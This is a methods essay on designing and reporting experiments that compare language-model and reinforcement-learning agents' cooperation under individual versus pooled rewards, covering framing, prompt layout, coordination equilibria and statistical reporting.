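In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross told some players that a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma was the "Wall Street Game" and others that it was the "Community Game". They ran one experiment with American college students and another with Israeli pilots. Players cooperated more in the Community Game, both in the first round and overall, and the difference was far larger than people had predicted. The players' reputations did not help predict who would cooperate.

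The same kind of change is easy to make in a pooled version, because it is natural to call the players a team once they share a reward. Language models can respond strongly to this kind of wording. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Lorè and Heydari in which three older models played the same games, framed as a business meeting or as a conversation between friends. The games included the Prisoner's Dilemma and Prisoner's Delight, an aligned-incentive game in which cooperating is the best choice whatever the partner does. Each cooperation rate comes from 300 decisions.

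| Model | Dilemma, business | Dilemma, friends | Aligned game, business | Aligned game, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 32% | 19% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMa-2 | 3% | 91% | 86% | 100% |

A tester who compared GPT-3.5 in the business dilemma and in the friendly aligned game would find a rise of 35 percentage points from the first to the second. The payoffs account for only 10 or 11 of those points, and the wording for most of the rest.

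Using the same wording in both versions isn't enough, as GPT-4's results show. Changing the payoffs raised its cooperation by 100 points in the business story and by 1 point in the friendly one. A tester who used only the business story would conclude that GPT-4's choices depended heavily on its own payoff, while one who used only the friendly story would conclude that they hardly depended on it. The two games are not a matched pair. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also had to read the rates off published charts, but chart-reading errors could not produce differences this large.

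Newer models can be just as sensitive. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to vote for option A or B. Voters who choose A always survive, while those who choose B die if too few others choose it. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials when the prompt described the risk to the individual voter, and in 68.8% when told that everyone would survive if more than half chose B. The Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the DeepSeek models went only from 25% to 35%.

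Wang and Zhang treat the two prompts as logically equivalent, which is nearly right, except that the second doesn't say what happens if exactly half choose B. Everyone also survives if everyone chooses A, but only the second prompt mentions everyone surviving, and only for B. The wording may therefore have suggested which outcome the models should aim for, as the word "team" could in a pooled game.

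Some studies have found smaller effects. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) recast repeated games as decisions by the head of a company, and its main findings did not change. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reworded a public-goods game as a "community project". Llama-3.3-70B gave 93.5% of its tokens under the original wording and 94.0% under the new one. The share of free riders among o1-mini agents fell from 69% to 46%, yet the paper concludes that the wording did not significantly change the models' core behaviour. A fall of 23 percentage points is too large to ignore when measuring a gap between two versions, even though o1-mini still contributed much less than Llama.

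The layout of a prompt can change how often a model cooperates. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the same payoff-maximising character in plain prose, as a bulleted list and as a table. Switching between two of these formats changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by 76 points, but changed another model's rate by 1 point.

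Such large effects of layout seem to be the exception. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Changes to the content or design of a game altered behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, while changes only to its presentation did so in 8 of 71. In one of those eight, though, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered a model's cooperation by 58 points.

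The two versions of the parcel prompt can share almost every word. For each delivery, the prompt can list how many coins go to the agent that made it and to each of the other three agents. The individual version reads 10, 0, 0, 0 and the pooled version reads 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5. Both can tell each agent to earn as many coins as it can for itself. In the pooled version, following this instruction also serves the group, so the tester doesn't need to mention a team. The tester should shuffle the order of the actions in the same way in both versions.

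### Crossing payoff with wording

To measure how much the wording matters, the tester can run both payoff rules with both wordings. Suppose the four combinations give these average totals, in parcels.

| | Neutral wording | Team wording |
|---|---|---|
| Individual payoff | 50 | 65 |
| Pooled payoff | 70 | 80 |

Pooling the payoff adds 20 parcels with neutral wording and 15 with team wording. A tester who compares the individual payoff with neutral wording to the pooled payoff with team wording finds a difference of 30 parcels. Attributing all of it to the payoff overstates the incentive gap by 10 parcels relative to the neutral-wording gap, or by 15 relative to the team-wording gap.

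Team wording alone adds 15 parcels and pooling alone adds 20, but together they add 30 instead of 35. This may be because some agents help when given either a friendly description or a share of the reward, and help no more when given both. A tester should therefore report the effect of pooling under both wordings. If only one number can be reported, the effect under neutral wording is the natural choice, because that wording is less likely to supply a motive of its own.

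Other features may need the same treatment. Han and colleagues told some agents "You are cooperative" and others "You are selfish". At the two smallest payoff scales, all five models cooperated more often when the prompt called them selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini did the opposite. Testing the line at only one payoff scale could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about its effect. Crossing six features with two settings each would give 64 combinations, so a tester can cross the one or two that seem most likely to matter and keep the rest fixed.

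### Familiar games

A language model's training data probably includes many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the model may repeat a familiar answer instead of working out the payoffs. This affects the two versions differently because the individual version is often a famous game and the pooled version isn't. The model may also treat the pooled version as the famous game and give an answer that doesn't fit the changed payoffs.

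*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out the game's name and the prison story for this reason. That may not be enough, since a model can recognise the game from its payoffs. Bin Tareaf therefore asks each model, outside the game, whether it can name the experiment from the instructions. He also runs three versions of each game, one with a new story, one with a new story and different numbers, and one with payoffs that make the well-known result unprofitable.

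In his ultimatum game, for example, a player who refuses an offer normally gets nothing. In the altered version, refusing pays 40 points, so a player who wants the most points should refuse any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models moved its threshold to 40, two moved part of the way, and two moved in the wrong direction. Models like these would probably show a small incentive gap whatever their motives.

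Disguising a game doesn't always change how well a model plays it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) turned tic-tac-toe into a game of choosing numbers from 1 to 9, in which the first player to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The models often recognised the game and played about as well as before. A tester can run both versions of the parcel game with a second story, such as boats passing through a lock. If the gap between the versions stays about the same, familiarity with the first story is unlikely to explain it.

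### Order of play

People who play both versions understand the rules better by the second, and they may also have formed a habit of helping or still resent a partner who didn't help. Saijo and colleagues found that players gave more in the aligned game when they played it second. Half the participants should therefore start with one version and half with the other. The tester can also compare only the first version each person played, which removes these order effects but uses only half the data.

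Gavassa Pérez varied the order in two ways, because his students also rated how moral each choice was. Some rated the choices before playing and others afterwards, in case thinking about morality made them more generous. Each student's pay depended on only one of the games, drawn at random at the end, so they could not rely on earnings from one game when playing the next.

With language models, the tester can keep earlier games from affecting later ones by starting each game in a new conversation with no memory of the others. If reinforcement-learning agents switch from individual to pooled rewards partway through training, another group should train for the same total time on individual rewards alone, to show how much of any change comes from practice.

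### Who the partners are

An agent can behave differently when its partners are described differently, even if the partners stay the same. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had GPT-4o play a public-goods game with Claude Sonnet 4. Each player had 10 points a round to keep or contribute. The prompt described the partner as "another AI agent" in some games and falsely as GPT-4o in others.

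Telling GPT-4o that it was playing itself lowered its contribution by 2.3 points when both players were instructed to put collective welfare first, and raised it by 3.0 points when both were instructed to maximise their own payoff. If a tester used these instructions as a rough substitute for pooled and individual rewards, naming the partner would therefore shrink the gap in contributions between the two by 5.3 points out of 10.

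The effect was not stable. When Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models who their partner was and no longer asked for their reasoning, the two differences shrank to 0.5 points less and 0.1 points more. In games with four real copies of Sonnet 4, copies told to put collective welfare first gave up to 2.5 points more when they were told they were playing themselves, although Sonnet 4 had given slightly less in the two-player games. A tester should describe the partners the same way in both versions and check whether changing that description changes the gap.

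Scripted partners allow a narrower test. Suppose three scripted agents help on alternate turns. The fourth agent then has reliable partners, so if it never helps, the reason can't be that it expects them to let it down. But its choices may not carry over to games with real partners, as Malenfant found with Fable 5.

### Floors and ceilings

A score near the top of its range can't rise much. Llama-3.3-70B already gave 93.5% of its tokens before *Corrupted by Reasoning* changed the wording, so a friendlier story could have added at most 6.5 points. GPT-4 cooperated every time in the aligned game with both stories, so neither story stopped it from cooperating, but the stories could still have had different effects. If the parcels were so easy to deliver that every group reached 98 or more, the payoff effect would be close to zero regardless of the agents' motives.

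A game can also be too hard. If the agents never work out that helping speeds up deliveries, they will deliver about 50 parcels in both versions, and the incentive gap will be zero. A short pilot can reveal either problem. The tester can then change the difficulty of both versions in the same way, for example by making a lone carrier more or less likely to get over the hill.

A ceiling can also make two similar payoff effects look different. In the crossed design, pooling adds 20 parcels out of a possible 50 with neutral wording (40%), and 15 out of a possible 35 with team wording (43%), where the possible gain is the distance to the best total. Team wording therefore weakens the payoff effect when measured in parcels, but not when measured as a share of the possible gain. This is one reason to publish the totals themselves.

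### Did the coordination problem survive?

Pooling the rewards can create or remove a coordination problem, so the tester needs to compare the two versions before running them. In the parcel game, each of the four agents can either carry a parcel or help one of the other three, so each turn has 256 possible combinations of actions, few enough for a computer to check them all.

| | Individual version | Pooled version |
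|---|---|---|
| Equilibria in one turn | 1 | 12 |
| Expected loss to a carrier whose helper goes to the wrong partner | 7.5 of 10 coins | 1.9 of 5 coins |
| Parcels delivered by a scripted rota in 50 turns | 100 | 100 |

The pooled version poses a coordination problem that the individual version doesn't. In the individual version, carrying is always best for a selfish agent, so the only equilibrium is for all four to carry, and no agent has to predict what the others will do. In the pooled version, any arrangement with two carriers and a separate helper for each is an equilibrium. There are six ways to choose the two helpers and two ways to assign them to the carriers, which gives 12 equilibria, and the agents have to settle on one. If the pooled group delivers 70 parcels instead of 100, the missing 30 may come from this added difficulty.

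One remedy is to announce a rota in both versions. On odd turns, agent 1 can either carry parcels or help agent 3, and agent 2 can either carry parcels or help agent 4. On even turns, the pairs swap roles. Each version then has only one equilibrium. Agents never help in the version where they keep their own rewards, and always help in the version where they share them. If the pooled total rises from 70 to 95 with the rota, the group was losing 25 parcels because it couldn't settle who should help whom.

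The rota removes the coordination problem from both versions. To keep it, the tester could pay 3 coins for useful help, giving them to the helper in the individual version and splitting them four ways in the pooled version. Helping an unaided carrier would then earn a selfish agent slightly more than the 2.5 coins it expects from carrying alone. Both versions would have the same 12 equilibria. In the individual version, the agents would still disagree about who should help, because a carrier with a helper earns 10 coins and the helper earns only 3.

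Two versions with the same number of equilibria can still differ in difficulty. In the game with the 3-coin fee, a carrier whose helper goes to the wrong partner loses 7.5 coins in the individual version but only 2.6 in the pooled version, because all four agents share the loss. Relying on a partner is less risky in the pooled version, as it was in the Stag Hunt after the payoffs were summed. Some of the incentive gap would then reflect this lower risk, and the tester should report this.

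The rota script ignores the rewards, so it should deliver 100 parcels in both versions. A different score would mean that the tester had accidentally changed something else, such as the chance of getting over the hill. A random script, in which each agent tosses a coin to decide whether to carry or help and chooses at random whom to help, provides a baseline of about 57 parcels. A group that scores no better than this has shown little sign of coordination.

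Most games are too long for the tester to count equilibria, so the tester can instead train several groups separately in each version and then mix their members. A large fall in the total suggests that the groups had settled on different conventions, as Stastny and colleagues found with their agents. If mixing lowers the total in the pooled version but not in the individual one, the conversion has probably created a coordination problem.

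The prompt may also accidentally help agents coordinate. In one of Bin Tareaf's games, 24 agents had to agree on one of ten names, and all of them saw the list in the same order. When each agent saw its own shuffled list, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models. A pooled prompt that lists payments to agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 could likewise suggest that the first two should help. If the individual prompt doesn't contain the same list, only the pooled agents get this hint.

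### What to report

Readers need the raw total for each version and each wording, because an incentive gap of 20 could come from totals of 50 and 70 or of 78 and 98. They also need counts of what the agents did. Guo and colleagues, for example, count cleaned river tiles and mined gold as well as rewards. In the parcel game, the useful count is how many turns each agent spent helping, because a total of 50 could mean that nobody ever helped, or that agents often helped but went to the same carrier.

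The report should give the best possible total and say how it was found. For the parcels, the tester can check every combination, so the best total is known to be exactly 100. If the figure comes from a script or from the best group in the experiment, the report should call it a lower bound.

The tester should estimate uncertainty from whole games, because the turns within a game are not independent. An agent that receives help on one turn may return it on the next. Han and colleagues therefore resampled whole pairs of players instead of single decisions. Suppose the tester plays 20 games in each of the four conditions and the totals have a standard deviation of 18 parcels. Each average then has a standard error of about 4. The payoff effect of 20 has a standard error of 5.7, so it is unlikely to be chance. The difference of 5 between the two payoff effects has a standard error of 8, so the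 tester can't tell from these games whether team wording weakens the effect of pooling.

For reinforcement learning, the training budget includes the number of steps and separate training runs, and the effort put into choosing settings for each version. Tuning the settings only on individual rewards may put the pooled group at a disadvantage. The report should also show how scores changed during training, because a pooled group that was still improving at the end could have reached a higher baseline. For language models, the equivalent details are the exact model version, the sampling settings and any limit on answer length.

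Published prompts let readers find mistakes that don't show in the totals. Han and colleagues report that their Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties but told the agents to maximise a reward. They also counted a model's choice as defection after three unreadable answers in a row. A rule like that could create a false incentive gap if unreadable answers were more common in the individual version, so a report should give the number of unreadable answers in each version.

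Finally, the report should include the results with scripted partners. When one agent joins three scripted agents that follow the rota, the group delivers 100 parcels if the agent always helps on its turn and 87.5 on average if it never helps. Never helping earns the agent about 62 coins more in the individual version and about 31 fewer in the pooled version. If an agent's group delivers 100 parcels with pooled rewards and 87.5 with individual ones, the agent knows how to follow the rota but stops helping when it no longer shares in the reward.
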